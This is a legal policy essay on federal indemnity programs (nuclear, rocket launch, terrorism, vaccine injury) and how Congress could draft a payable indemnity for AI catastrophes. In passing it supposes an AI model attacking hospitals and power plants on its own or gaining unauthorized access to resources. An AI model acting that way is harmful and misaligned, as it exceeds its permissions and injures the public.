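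In 1966 the government sold about 117,000 tons of leftover radioactive material "as is" to a company for $126,500. The buyer hoped to extract uranium and other metals from it, but its lender soon foreclosed and, beginning in June 1967, sold some of the material to Cotter Corporation. Cotter shipped most of its purchase to Colorado, and in 1973 some of the rest went to a landfill near St. Louis. Starting in 2012, more than 500 people sued Cotter, Mallinckrodt and others, claiming that the material had made them ill or killed their relatives. Cotter settled, and in 2022 it asked the Court of Federal Claims to order the United States to pay its costs of $14,961,418.74.

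Cotter had not worked on Mallinckrodt's contract, and the government had never signed an indemnity with Cotter. The Court of Federal Claims dismissed the case because it found too little connection between Cotter's handling of the material and the work the government had agreed to cover.

The Federal Circuit reversed that decision in February 2025. Judge Taranto held that the words "shall indemnify" allowed Cotter to sue for money, just as "shall pay" had allowed the health insurers to sue in *Maine Community*. The 1957 statute defined a "person indemnified" to include "any other person who may be liable." Congress narrowed that definition in 1962, but only for foreign accidents.

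Cotter also had to show that its liability arose "out of or in connection with" Mallinckrodt's contract. The judge found its allegations sufficient for the case to continue because Mallinckrodt had created the dangerous material under the contract, the government had sold it to avoid disposing of it, and a court could find that later harm to the public was reasonably foreseeable. The ruling also let Cotter sue under the 1962 agreement itself, as a company the agreement was meant to benefit. Cotter could sue even though it had made no formal demand for payment.

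The Department of Justice objected that the statute let the government decide whether to indemnify companies it licensed to handle nuclear material, and that the government had decided not to indemnify Cotter. This is its best argument, because the ruling may give Cotter, through another company's contract, the protection that the government withheld from Cotter's own license. The Federal Circuit had good reason to read "any other person" broadly. Its foreseeability test is less satisfactory, because nuclear material stays dangerous for centuries and it is hard to say when a later owner's mistake stops being foreseeable.

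The Federal Circuit refused to rehear the case in October 2025. The Supreme Court declined to take it on May 26, 2026, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *SCOTUS Passes on US Challenge to Nuclear Indemnification Ruling* (2026). The 2025 ruling sent the case back to the lower court without awarding Cotter any money, and Cotter still had to prove its claim there.

Even so, Cotter started from a much stronger position than DuPont or Shell. The government did not cite the Anti-Deficiency Act as a ground for dismissal, presumably because Congress had plainly authorized the indemnity. The two sides could therefore argue about whom the indemnity covered rather than whether officials had the power to promise it. Even with that authorization, payment was not quick. Cotter asked for its money sixty years after the government signed the agreement, and four years later the courts had decided only that its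 case could go ahead.

If Congress copied Price-Anderson's broad definitions for AI, a company that bought a copy of a developer's model, retrained it and caused a disaster might claim under the developer's indemnity. Congress might want that result, since victims would have a source of payment whoever was at fault, but it should choose it deliberately.

### The objection that the Act subsidizes risk

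Critics argue that Price-Anderson subsidizes nuclear power by lowering its insurance costs and sparing companies the full cost of the worst accidents, which also gives them less reason to prevent those accidents. Supporters answer that victims are more likely to be paid than they would be through ordinary lawsuits, and that the act has cost taxpayers little so far.

For large commercial reactors, the subsidy now comes mainly from the limit on liability, because the government has not promised to pay for an accident. The shared payments give owners some reason to care about safety throughout the industry, because a company with ten reactors could owe almost $1.7 billion after an accident at a competitor's plant. But the payments do little to reward an individual company for being careful, since careful and careless owners pay the same amount per reactor.

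The concern about carelessness is stronger for Department of Energy contractors, who have federal protection even for willful misconduct. In its 2023 report, the department replied that the indemnity "supports nuclear safety practices and outcomes," is cost-effective and has no adequate alternative. Since 1988 the department has been able to fine indemnified contractors that break its nuclear safety rules. Fines on a nonprofit contractor cannot exceed the fees it earns in a year. Employees and directors who knowingly and willfully break the rules can be criminally prosecuted.

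The department is defending a program it runs and depends on, but its reply is partly persuasive. A fine can punish unsafe work before anyone gets hurt, whereas accident liability comes afterward and may exceed what the company can pay. If contractors had to buy their own insurance, they would probably pass much of the cost to the government through higher prices, so the indemnity may be less of a subsidy than it looks. The argument that the indemnity is cheap is harder to judge, because the lack of a catastrophic claim so far is weak evidence here too.

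The safety benefit, however, comes from the fines and inspections, which the indemnity makes more necessary. They work only if the agency knows what safe practice requires and can tell when a contractor falls short. An agency that indemnified an AI developer would need similarly enforceable rules. Otherwise, the indemnity would remove one reason for the developer to be careful without replacing it.

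## Federal promises for rocket launches, terrorism losses and vaccines

Congress has also offered federal help to rocket companies, insurers that cover terrorism and makers of emergency vaccines. The legal rights to payment differ widely among these programs, although the public hears roughly the same description of each, that the government pays when private insurance is not enough. An insurer could collect after a terrorist attack without a new vote in Congress, but the victims of a rocket accident might have to wait for a vote that never came. For vaccines, Congress let injured people sue the United States in 1976, with no limit on total payments. In 2005 it barred nearly all lawsuits by injured people and instead offered them a fund that holds money only if Congress provides it.

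### Rocket launches

A company needs a license from the FAA to launch a rocket commercially from the United States. Section 50914 of title 51, reproduced in GovInfo's *Title 51—National and Commercial Space Programs*, requires the company to carry liability insurance, or show that it could pay from its own resources, for the "maximum probable loss" to third parties. The FAA calculates this figure for each operation. The Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Space Launch and Reentry Regulations* (2025) explains that it is the largest loss the agency reasonably expects, not the worst that could happen. For third-party claims, the requirement is capped at $500 million or the most insurance available worldwide at a reasonable cost, whichever is less.

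The policy must also protect the government and the company's contractors and customers. These parties waive most claims against one another, so the insurance mainly covers claims by people who were not involved in the launch.

Section 50915 covers claims above the insurance. "To the extent provided in advance in an appropriation law," the Secretary of Transportation "shall provide for the payment" of successful claims against the licensee, its contractors and its customers. That condition appears in the current text at PolicyRisk's *Paying Claims Exceeding Liability Insurance and Financial Responsibility Requirements*. Without it, the wording would look much like the "shall pay" under which the health insurers won $12 billion in *Maine Community*. If Congress has not appropriated the money in advance, payment requires a new law passed after the accident.

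The condition is easy to miss. When Congress extended the program in December 2024, SpaceNews reported that above the insured amount "the government would pay those additional claims." Ground Based Space Matters' *U.S. Space Launch and Reentry “Indemnification”* (2018) rightly puts the last word of its title in quotation marks, because the statutory section mostly sets up a vote on whether to provide the money.

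The federal layer is capped at $1.5 billion per launch, plus inflation since January 1, 1989. Measured by consumer prices, that is about $4 billion in 2026. Cackley, a GAO official, told Congress that the company is again responsible for anything above the cap. No law requires the company to insure against that amount. The government will not pay for harm caused by the licensee's willful misconduct, but it may pay claims that the required insurance doesn't cover because of an exclusion usual in that insurance market.

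If a rocket falls on a town and causes $3 billion of damage, and the company has $500 million of insurance, the government follows a procedure close to the one for nuclear losses above the Price-Anderson limit. The Secretary surveys the damage, and once a court determination indicates that the claims may exceed the insurance, the President has 90 days to send Congress a compensation plan. The Senate must consider the plan within 60 days of continuous session and cannot debate it for more than ten hours. The statutory section sets no such timetable for the House.

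A plan for a single event "may not be for more than $1,500,000,000," and this limit, unlike the ceiling on payments, does not rise with inflation. In the example, $2.5 billion of claims fall within the federal layer, but the President could propose a plan for only $1.5 billion of them. Congress could still appropriate the other $1 billion through an ordinary bill, without the Senate's fast procedure. The two figures matched when the program was new. The gap between them is probably a drafting oversight, and inflation widens it every year.

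If Congress appropriated no money, the launch company would owe the $2.5 billion and the victims would depend on what it could pay. A suit against the United States would almost certainly fail, because the opening condition closely resembles the wording that led a court to reject Greenlee County's claim for its full federal payment. Victims abroad would be somewhat better off, because they have a remedy that American victims lack. The Liability Convention of 1972 makes the United States liable for damage that its space objects do in other countries, so a foreign government could press a claim whatever Congress had decided.

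The program has paid nothing so far. In 2012 GAO found that no third-party claim anywhere had ever exceeded a launch company's private insurance, and there is no report of a federal payment since. GAO also noted that the governments of China, France and Russia put no limit on their coverage. According to *US Commercial Launches of Space Nuclear Systems* (2025), the Transportation Department and the FAA have noted that the limits of private insurance could put American launch companies at a disadvantage against foreign competitors with unlimited government backing. For a victim, though, the limit on American coverage probably matters less than the requirement that Congress vote on any federal payment.

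Section 50915 applies only to licenses for which the FAA receives a complete application by September 30, 2028. Launches after that date under those licenses keep whatever protection the section gives. Congress extended the deadline nine times between 1999 and 2024, twice after the previous deadline had passed.

An AI developer with the same arrangement would have $500 million of insurance against its $80 billion catastrophe and could hope for about $4 billion from Congress. It would owe the remaining $75.5 billion itself.

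### Terrorism losses

Until September 2001, standard commercial insurance policies covered terrorism (Hemenway 2026, *Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop Prompted by 9/11 Still Waits for Reauthorization*). After the attacks this cover nearly disappeared, and developers struggled to get loans for large buildings without it. Congress responded with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of November 2002. The act requires commercial property and casualty insurers to offer terrorism cover, and in return the government shares their losses from a large attack without charging them in advance.

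For terrorism losses, Congress enacted the promise and the funding together. The Treasury Secretary "shall pay the Federal share of compensation for insured losses," and a separate provision appropriates "such sums as may be necessary" to do so. Because this is a permanent indefinite appropriation, the Anti-Deficiency Act does not prevent payment.

Before an insurer receives any of that money, the Treasury Secretary must consult the Attorney General and the Secretary of Homeland Security and certify that the event was an act of terrorism. The definition requires, among other things, that someone committed the act to coerce the public or influence the government. Insured losses across the industry must also exceed $200 million in the year. The insurer then pays a deductible equal to 20 percent of the premiums it earned the year before in the lines of insurance the program covers. The government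 pays 80 percent of the insurer's losses above the deductible.

An insurer with $5 billion of such premiums has a deductible of $1 billion. If an attack costs it $6 billion, it pays the first $1 billion and a fifth of the other $5 billion, or $2 billion in total, and the government pays the remaining $4 billion. Depending on the size of the losses, the Treasury may later have to recover some or all of the government's share through a surcharge on commercial policyholders nationwide.

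The federal terrorism insurance program applies only to the first $100 billion of insured losses in a calendar year. Above that, neither the government nor any insurer that has met its deductible pays anything. If a series of attacks caused $125 billion of insured losses, policyholders would collect about 80 cents on the dollar and have no one to sue for the rest. The cap protects the insurance industry as well as the Treasury, at policyholders' expense. People without insurance get nothing from the program.

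After certification, an insurer that the Treasury refused to pay would have a strong case in the Court of Federal Claims. But the act makes the Secretary's decision on whether to certify final and bars any court from reviewing it. An administration that wanted to avoid a very large bill, or to avoid calling an attack terrorism, could therefore lawfully refuse certification, and insurers could then collect nothing from the standing appropriation.

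No Treasury Secretary has yet certified an act of terrorism, so the program has paid no claims. The Treasury did not certify the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing, which caused little insured property damage and would have fallen far below the program's payment threshold even if certified.

The federal terrorism insurance program expires at the end of 2027, and in late 2026 Congress was close to renewing it. The House passed its bill in June by 373 votes to 15 (Recamara 2026, *Senate committee clears TRIA extension as brokers flag market uncertainty*). The Senate passed its own, S. 4395, by unanimous consent on September 28 (Hemenway 2026, *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*). Both bills would add seven years, but they set some of the program's thresholds differently, and Rosanes tells insurance brokers to watch those differences (2026, *Senate passes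 TRIA extension as House-Senate differences await resolution*). Newsroom America reported that the House majority leader's schedule listed a vote on terrorism insurance for the week of December 7.

Congress has renewed the program four times, in 2005, 2007, 2015 and 2019. Business groups want an early decision because a one-year policy sold in mid-2027 would run past the deadline, and its insurer has to know before then whether the government will share the losses. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Support for S. 4395, the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program Reauthorization Act* (2026) urged senators to approve the bill, and an insurers' association told Hemenway that construction projects need the coverage to secure financing.

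None of this would help the AI developer if its model attacked hospitals and power plants of its own accord, since nobody would have been trying to coerce anyone. If terrorists stole a copy and used it for the same attack, the Treasury could certify the event, but the money would go to insurers, and only for losses their policies covered.

### The swine flu vaccine of 1976

In early 1976 an Army recruit at Fort Dix, New Jersey, died of a strain of swine flu that doctors feared could cause a pandemic. President Ford proposed to vaccinate the whole country. The manufacturers' insurers then announced they would not cover the vaccine. They were worried less that the vaccine was dangerous than about the cost of defending lawsuits from people who fell ill by coincidence soon after an injection, as many would in a population that size. The manufacturers would not supply the vaccine without insurance.

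In August 1976, Congress removed the companies from the lawsuits rather than indemnifying them. The statute provided that the United States "shall be liable" for injuries caused by the acts of program participants, and this remedy replaced any suit against those participants, including manufacturers, distributors and the organizations that gave the injections free of charge. Claimants could rely on any theory that state law would have allowed against the company, including strict liability, which does not require proof of negligence. Cases followed the Federal Tort Claims Act, so claimants had to apply to the government before suing, and a judge heard the case without a jury. The government could still recover its costs from a negligent manufacturer.

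A person injured by the swine flu vaccine had a claim against the Treasury from the start, unlike the victims of an indemnified company, so compensation did not depend on the manufacturer's solvency. The money came from the Judgment Fund, and Congress removed the Fund's limit on each judgment in 1977, before most of the cases were decided.

The program ran for about ten weeks and vaccinated more than 40 million people. Officials suspended it in December 1976 after reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis that is usually temporary but can be fatal. The pandemic never came. Roughly 4,000 people filed claims, seeking more than $3 billion in total. In 1978 the government announced that claimants with Guillain-Barré syndrome would have to prove only that the vaccine had caused their illness, not that anyone had been negligent.

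The United States eventually paid about $90 million, or a little over $2 for each person vaccinated. Congress had accepted a liability with no maximum, and it proved quite affordable partly because officials could stop the injections when the reports came in. If the illness had taken two years to appear, the government would have been liable for most of the population.

### The PREP Act and COVID-19

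Congress took nearly the opposite approach in the Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness (PREP) Act of December 2005. When the Secretary of Health and Human Services issues a declaration covering a vaccine, drug or device for use against a health threat, the companies that make and distribute the product, and the people who administer it, "shall be immune from suit and liability under Federal and State law" while the declaration is in effect. The only exception is for death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct. A claimant must bring that case in the federal court in Washington, D.C., and prove it by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than most civil suits require.

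In exchange, injured people can apply to the Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program. The Congressional Research Service's *Compensation for COVID-19 Vaccine Injuries* (2023) describes the program as their sole remedy while a declaration is in effect. The program covers lost income, death benefits and medical costs that no one else has reimbursed, according to CIDRAP's *HHS seeks to add COVID-19 countermeasure injuries to federal compensation program*. It does not pay for pain and suffering.

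The Secretary has a duty to compensate, but only "after amounts have by law been provided for the Fund." The act created the fund without putting any money in it. For COVID-19, Congress let the department move some of its emergency money into the fund, and has since made small annual appropriations to the program. If Congress had provided nothing, injured people could not have sued the United States for compensation. The act lets them go straight to court against the manufacturer if the fund has no money, but only for willful misconduct, which very few could hope to prove.

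A manufacturer is therefore immune as soon as the Secretary signs a declaration, whatever Congress does afterward, but compensation for its customers depends on an appropriation.

The pandemic overwhelmed the program. GAO counted 491 claims in its first decade and 13,333 in response to COVID-19. HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026), from the health agency that runs the program, shows what had become of the COVID-19 claims by June 1, 2026:

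| Outcome | Claims |
|---|---|
| Still waiting for a decision | 6,745 |
| Denied: requested medical records not submitted | 2,944 |
| Denied: missed the filing deadline | 2,633 |
| Denied: standard of proof not met or no covered injury | 1,457 |
| Denied: product not covered or not specified | 264 |
| Eligible for compensation | 109 |
| **Total** | **14,152** |

Only 60 of the 109 eligible claimants had received money. Another 45 were waiting for the agency to calculate their benefits, and four had no expenses the program covers.

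The agency had thus approved about 1.5 percent of the claims it had decided. The medical test is less strict than that figure suggests, because the agency made most of its denials on procedural grounds, without reaching the medical evidence. Among the 1,566 claimants whom the agency either found eligible or turned down on the grounds of proof or injury, 7 percent succeeded. Claimants have only one year from the day they received the product to file, and someone who is slow to connect an illness with an injection can easily miss that deadline. Claimants cannot ask a court to review a denial.

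The payments have been small. By April 1, 2025, the program had paid a total of about $3.04 million on 30 COVID-19 claims (HRSA, 2025). One person with a rare clotting disorder received $2.56 million, another claim was paid $370,376, and the other 28 payments averaged about $4,100.

At that point the government had spent roughly one cent on compensation for each American vaccinated against COVID-19, compared with more than $2 for swine flu, without adjusting for inflation. The comparison is rough because thousands of COVID-19 claims were still pending, the vaccines carry different risks, and most of the COVID-19 payments were for heart inflammation, which often clears up without large medical bills. But the legal differences must explain much of the gap, since swine flu claimants could recover for pain and suffering and challenge a denial in court.

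COVID-19 vaccines might eventually move to the ordinary federal program for vaccine injuries, which is funded by a tax on each dose and lets claimants appeal to a court, but they had not as of May 2026 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The health department was due to propose a smaller change in November 2026, a table of injuries that the current program would presume a COVID-19 product had caused. The table would help people whose claims failed for lack of proof, if their injury was listed. It would not by itself help those who had missed the deadline, and it would add no money to the fund.

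### What a claimant could do if Congress did nothing

This table compares the four statutes with the Price-Anderson indemnity for Energy Department contractors. The last column assumes that the loss has happened and that Congress passes no further law.

| Program | Authority | Cap | Source of money | Could a claimant sue? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket launches | The Transportation Secretary must pay, as far as Congress has provided money | $1.5 billion per launch in 1989 dollars, above the insurance | An appropriation that Congress has yet to make | Almost certainly not the United States; victims can sue the launch company |
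| Terrorism losses | The Treasury must pay its share of insured losses from a certified act | $100 billion of insured losses a year | Permanent indefinite appropriation | Yes, an insurer could, but not over a refusal to certify |
| Swine flu vaccine, 1976 | The United States is liable in place of the manufacturers | None | Judgment Fund | Yes, the injured person could sue the United States |
| PREP Act | The health department must compensate once the fund has money | No overall cap, but limited types of benefit | Emergency and annual appropriations | Not the United States; the manufacturer only for willful misconduct |
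| Price-Anderson, Energy Department contractors | The department must indemnify | $16.6 billion per accident in the United States | A later appropriation, or the Judgment Fund after a lawsuit | Yes, the contractor could |

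## What a statute for an AI catastrophe indemnity would have to say

None of the launch, terrorism and vaccine programs would pay if an AI model caused a catastrophe on its own. Several researchers, most of whom start from the nuclear law, have proposed a federal program that would. They explain in some detail how to price the risk and share it between industry and government, but say much less about the statute needed to authorize a federal promise and the appropriation needed to pay it.

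### Proposals for a federal program

Cristian Trout's *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024, revised July 2025) gives the most detailed design. Every developer that used more than a set amount of computing power to train a model would have to join an "AI Disaster Insurance Program" and pay a fee for each training run, and in return the government would indemnify the developer. The fee would depend on the estimated risk, so a developer could pay less by making a disaster less likely. Trout contrasts this with nuclear power, where the regulator set indemnity fees by multiplying a plant's maximum output by a fixed figure, so running a plant more safely did not lower the fee.

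No one has records of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a price, so Trout would have the government survey experts, including the developers, and pay them for informative answers. The scoring method, the Bayesian Truth Serum, rewards an answer that proves more common than the respondents as a group had predicted. Suppose 30 percent of experts put the yearly chance of a disaster above 1 in 1,000, but the group had predicted that only 15 percent would. Those experts would earn a bonus. In theory, experts earn the most by answering honestly, as long as each expects most of the others to be honest too. A developer would still gain from understating the risk, so Trout suggests that the government ignore a developer's own estimate when setting that developer's fee. If the experts all share the same mistake, the price will still be wrong.

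Trout suggests that an agency such as the Department of Homeland Security could estimate how bad each kind of disaster would be, but does not say who would sign the indemnities, whether the government would have a duty to pay, or what money it would use. Trout recommends spending the fees on AI programs in the public interest, which may be an excellent use of them but could leave nothing to pay victims. One such program would top up developers' contributions to safety research, using a formula that favors projects with many backers. If four developers each gave $1 million to the same project, the program would add $12 million.

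Trout notes that the program can also be seen as a tax on risk. That description fits the worst disasters, because there might be no government left to pay anyone. After a loss of $100 billion, which the country would survive, the payout would matter as much as the fee.

*Government-Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies* (Henson 2025), a Georgia State University Law Review article, also proposes a program similar to Price-Anderson. Its examples are medical risk tools and self-driving vehicles, which seem more likely to cause many separate injuries than one enormous loss. In the article's abstract, Henson promises a framework, a pricing model and rules for oversight, but mentions neither a source of federal money nor the Anti-Deficiency Act.

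*The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), by Gregory Allen for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, recommends that Congress move more slowly. Allen wants Congress to prepare a federal layer above private insurance and an industry pool, but to gather data on losses before setting the federal layer's size. The statute would define the kind of model failure it covers, the size of loss that triggers it and the official who certifies the event. Allen does not say how Congress would fund the federal layer. He describes insurers withdrawing from AI risk. State regulators have approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests to exclude it from business policies, and specialist AI policies cover at most about $50 million. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent checks on AI systems, sponsored the research.

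CSIS describes the federal government as standing behind both private layers of the nuclear system. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes a third layer that the government covers. Trout had by then joined the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which led that report and has a commercial interest in AI insurance. Both descriptions are out of date for large commercial reactors, because the federal indemnity for them has practically disappeared. A bill that copied today's rules for large reactors would give an AI developer no federal money. Drafters should instead start from the indemnity for Energy Department contractors.

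### Bonds and mutual insurance

Reti and Weil propose a private alternative in *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (AI Frontiers, 2026). A developer would set up a separate company to sell catastrophe bonds to investors. The company would hold the investors' money as collateral, and the developer would pay the investors a yearly return. If a disaster met the bond's conditions, the collateral would go toward the damage and the investors would lose it.

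This arrangement needs no appropriation and cannot violate the Anti-Deficiency Act, because the government doesn't promise to pay anything. The money is also available before a disaster happens. Congress would have to act only if it wanted to require developers to buy the cover, an option Reti and Weil suggest.

Catastrophe bonds would raise only small amounts, however. Reti and Weil estimate that investors would want a return of 10 to 14 percent a year. At those rates, if five large developers each paid $10 million annually, they could support bonds worth about $350 million to $500 million. The market might grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years, but even $5 billion would cover only a twentieth of a $100 billion loss. Trout and colleagues note that catastrophe bonds supply only about 0.5 percent of cyber insurance, because investors must put up the full amount in advance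 and charge heavily for it.

Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, prefers a mutual, an insurer that the AI companies would own together. If they did not form one, the government could require developers to carry insurance and push insurers into a joint pool to provide it. A mutual's members would have good reason to watch one another's safety practices. But a mutual can pay only what its members and its own insurers have put in or can raise, and the same catastrophe might damage all of them. A mutual could more plausibly provide the layer of coverage beneath a federal indemnity than replace one.

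### The 2026 bills and the White House accord

Most of the relevant proposals in Congress in 2026 would regulate AI developers or make them easier to sue. The broadest is the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June. It would override some state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). CSIS adds that it would require large developers to hire licensed auditors and would fine violators up to $1 million per violation per day. The draft probably contains no indemnity, since Allen describes none in it and urges Congress to start preparing one.

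The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Another law firm, ArentFox Schiff, reports in *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* (2026) that many observers doubt the draft will pass the House.

Other proposals would increase what a developer might owe:

- A Senate discussion draft, the Trump America AI Act, would impose a duty of care on companies that develop or deploy AI (Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026)).
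- Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy introduced a bill to make developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking, in both civil and criminal law (Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*).
- Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

The administration also favors liability over new rules. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks think existing liability law would work better. None of these accounts mentions an indemnity, which is unsurprising because a federal promise to pay a developer's damages would weaken the pressure liability creates. But if the bills pass, developers will have more reason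 to ask for an indemnity.

In late September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on AI safety. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary and covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. The companies would police themselves, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). There is no report that the government promised them an indemnity in return.

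A voluntary accord between a President and some companies could not have created a valid indemnity, because it is not a law and cannot authorize what the Anti-Deficiency Act forbids. An indemnity in the accord would have had the same defect as one in an agency head's letter, despite the more senior signature. According to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the accord was "morally binding." An unfunded promise to pay made on those terms would invite a coercive deficiency. Public Law 85-804 does give the President some authority to indemnify, but it is a poor fit for a developer's sales to the public.

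### The power to promise and the duty to pay

Congress would need to enact nine provisions to make an AI indemnity dependable. The indented wording below is illustrative, and a real bill would need many more definitions.

The statute should name the agency that may grant the indemnity. A general power to promote AI safety would not be enough, just as NOAA's general powers were not. Congress also has to choose between "may" and "shall." If an official merely may sign, each administration can decide which developers to protect. This version leaves no such choice:

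> The Secretary of the Treasury shall make an indemnity agreement with each developer of a covered model that meets the safety and insurance requirements of this Act.

A release from the Anti-Deficiency Act comes next. A clear power to grant an unlimited indemnity might be enough by itself, but one more sentence would avoid a dispute like the one in *Shell*. Price-Anderson's subsection (j) is the obvious model, though a new statute should also cover any later replacements for the provisions it lists, and should add the companion statute on contracts:

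> The Secretary may make these agreements before Congress appropriates money for them, and in amounts greater than any appropriation, notwithstanding sections 1341, 1342, and 1349 through 1351 of title 31, subchapter II of chapter 15 of title 31, section 6301 of title 41, or any successor to those provisions.

With those two provisions the official can sign lawfully, but the developer may still have no right to the money, as under the rocket launch program. The cure is a plain "shall pay" that does not wait for an appropriation. Congress should also leave out the defense indemnity's "just and reasonable" test, which a later administration could use to delay:

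> The United States shall pay each covered claim within 90 days after a court enters a final judgment on it or approves a settlement. This duty does not depend on any later appropriation.

### The money and the limit

The statute must then supply money, and one familiar phrase would fail to do it. Many federal laws say that "there are authorized to be appropriated" certain sums. Those words only invite Congress to vote the money in a later law. A standing appropriation has to make the appropriation itself. It should also have no expiry date, because claims may arrive decades later:

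> There is appropriated, out of any money in the Treasury not otherwise appropriated, whatever amount is necessary to make the payments that this Act requires, to remain available until expended.

Congress must next decide whether to cap the indemnity, and the statute should state that decision even if there is no cap. If the statute is silent, a court would probably treat the promise as uncapped, as the Supreme Court did in *Maine Community*, but it would take a lawsuit to settle the question. If there is a cap, the statute must also say whether it limits what the United States owes, the money the Treasury has available to pay, or what the developer owes its victims.

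A maximum per event also depends on what counts as one event. Suppose a single flaw makes thousands of copies of a model fail over several weeks in different industries. The developer would say there were thousands of events, each with its own $60 billion limit, and the Treasury would say there was one. Trout and colleagues advise private insurers to settle this question in their policies, by specifying what ties several losses together. A statute could do the same:

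> The United States shall pay no more than $60,000,000,000 for one covered event, adjusted each year for inflation. All losses from the same flaw in a model, or from one series of related actions, count as one event.

If Congress wanted no limit, it could replace this with "This Act sets no limit on total payments."

### The events and people it covers

After the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017, the drug company Merck and its insurers fought for years over whether the policies' exclusion for acts of war covered the attack. About $1.4 billion was at stake, and the parties settled in January 2024, a day before the New Jersey Supreme Court was due to hear the case. CSIS uses the dispute to argue that an AI statute must define what triggers the indemnity before a catastrophe happens. Allen expects that litigation over the trigger would otherwise take up the program's first decade.

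The definition should cover both a model that acts on its own and a person who misuses one, since it may be impossible to tell the two apart in the first months. It should also include lost business income, which the standard defense indemnity may not fully cover. The threshold has to be in dollars because the federal layer begins where private cover ends. Proposals for regulating AI may use different measures. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026), for example, reported on a draft bill from the AI company Anthropic that would limit when the government could act against a model, and the article's headline referred to 50 people at risk. A count of people might be a suitable threshold for stopping a dangerous model, but it is little help in deciding who should pay for the damage.

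Reti and Weil faced a related trade-off between speed and accuracy in designing their bonds. Waiting for courts to award damages is accurate but slow. Payment could instead be triggered automatically by something measurable, such as a model gaining unauthorized access to a set quantity of resources. That would be quick, but the chosen measure may miss the real catastrophe. They suggest setting money aside when the measurable event happens and releasing it once a court has confirmed liability. A federal statute could adopt a version of this by allowing small emergency payments early, as Price-Anderson does.

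Congress must also say whom the indemnity protects. Eastland reports that lawyers have few precedents for dividing responsibility between the company that builds a model and the business that uses it. If the indemnity protects only the developer, a hospital that ran the model might face the same lawsuits with no cover. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), Trout's companion paper, would solve this by making developers alone responsible for the worst harms, whether or not they were negligent. Without such a rule, a broader definition is safer for victims:

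> A covered event is one in which a covered model, whether it acts on its own or is misused, causes more than $15,000,000,000 in losses, counting deaths, injuries, property damage and lost business income. The indemnity protects any person legally liable for those losses.

The words "any person" would protect distant claimants like Cotter. They would also cover a terrorist who stole the model, so the bill would need to exclude people who cause harm deliberately. That exclusion should not prevent innocent victims from collecting.

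### Keeping the fees

If the program charges developers a fee, the statute must let the agency keep and spend it. It should also say whether fees go first to claims or to safety research, which Trout's design leaves unsettled.

The fees may be much too low. Trout recounts that early nuclear insurers estimated one serious incident in every 400 years of running a reactor, while a government report estimated one in 20,000. The insurers were much closer. If estimates for AI spanned the same range, the expected yearly cost of a $60 billion payment would be $150 million at the high end and $3 million at the low end. With fees set at either level, the fund would hold only a small part of $60 billion for decades, so the standing appropriation has to cover the shortfall.

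The next provision should therefore connect the two sources, so that a nearly empty AI fund could not block payment:

> The Secretary shall deposit all fees in the AI Indemnity Fund and may spend them on covered claims without further appropriation. The appropriation in this Act covers whatever the Fund cannot pay.

### Expiry and enforcement

Trout recommends an expiration date, so that Congress has to reconsider the program as the technology changes. But a date that ended existing promises would make them nearly worthless. Developers may release a model in one year and customers may still be running it ten years later. Congress could follow Price-Anderson's treatment of existing reactors and protect each model for as long as anyone uses it:

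> The Secretary may not make new agreements after December 31, 2036. Earlier agreements, and the appropriation that supports them, remain in force for every model they cover, whenever the harm occurs.

Under such generous terms, a developer could rush to release a model before the deadline, and the government would then be responsible for it indefinitely. Congress could require the developer to keep paying fees and accepting inspections as a condition of continued cover.

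The last provision names a court and says who may use it. A developer with a signed agreement can already sue in the Court of Federal Claims, but its victims would be safer with a right of their own. The statute should also let a court review an official's refusal to recognize an event, which terrorism insurers cannot obtain:

> Any protected person, or anyone to whom that person owes an unpaid judgment or approved settlement for a covered event, may sue the United States for payment in the Court of Federal Claims. The court may review a decision that no covered event occurred.

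A bill with all nine provisions would create a payable indemnity but could still be bad policy. The safety and insurance requirements mentioned in the first provision would largely determine whether the public got anything in return.

### A $100 billion loss

Suppose a covered model causes $100 billion of damage for which its developer is liable. Insurance and an industry pool pay the first $15 billion, roughly what the nuclear industry's two private layers provide. The table shows how much of the remaining $85 billion the government could pay under four kinds of promise if Congress passed no further law.

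| Federal promise | Federal payment | Total with the private $15 billion | Still unpaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncapped letter from an agency head | $0 | $15 billion | $85 billion |
| Clause limited to available funds, with $400 million left | $400 million | $15.4 billion | $84.6 billion |
| Statute "subject to appropriations," with none yet made | $0 | $15 billion | $85 billion |
| Duty to pay, with a standing appropriation capped at $60 billion | $60 billion | $75 billion | $25 billion |

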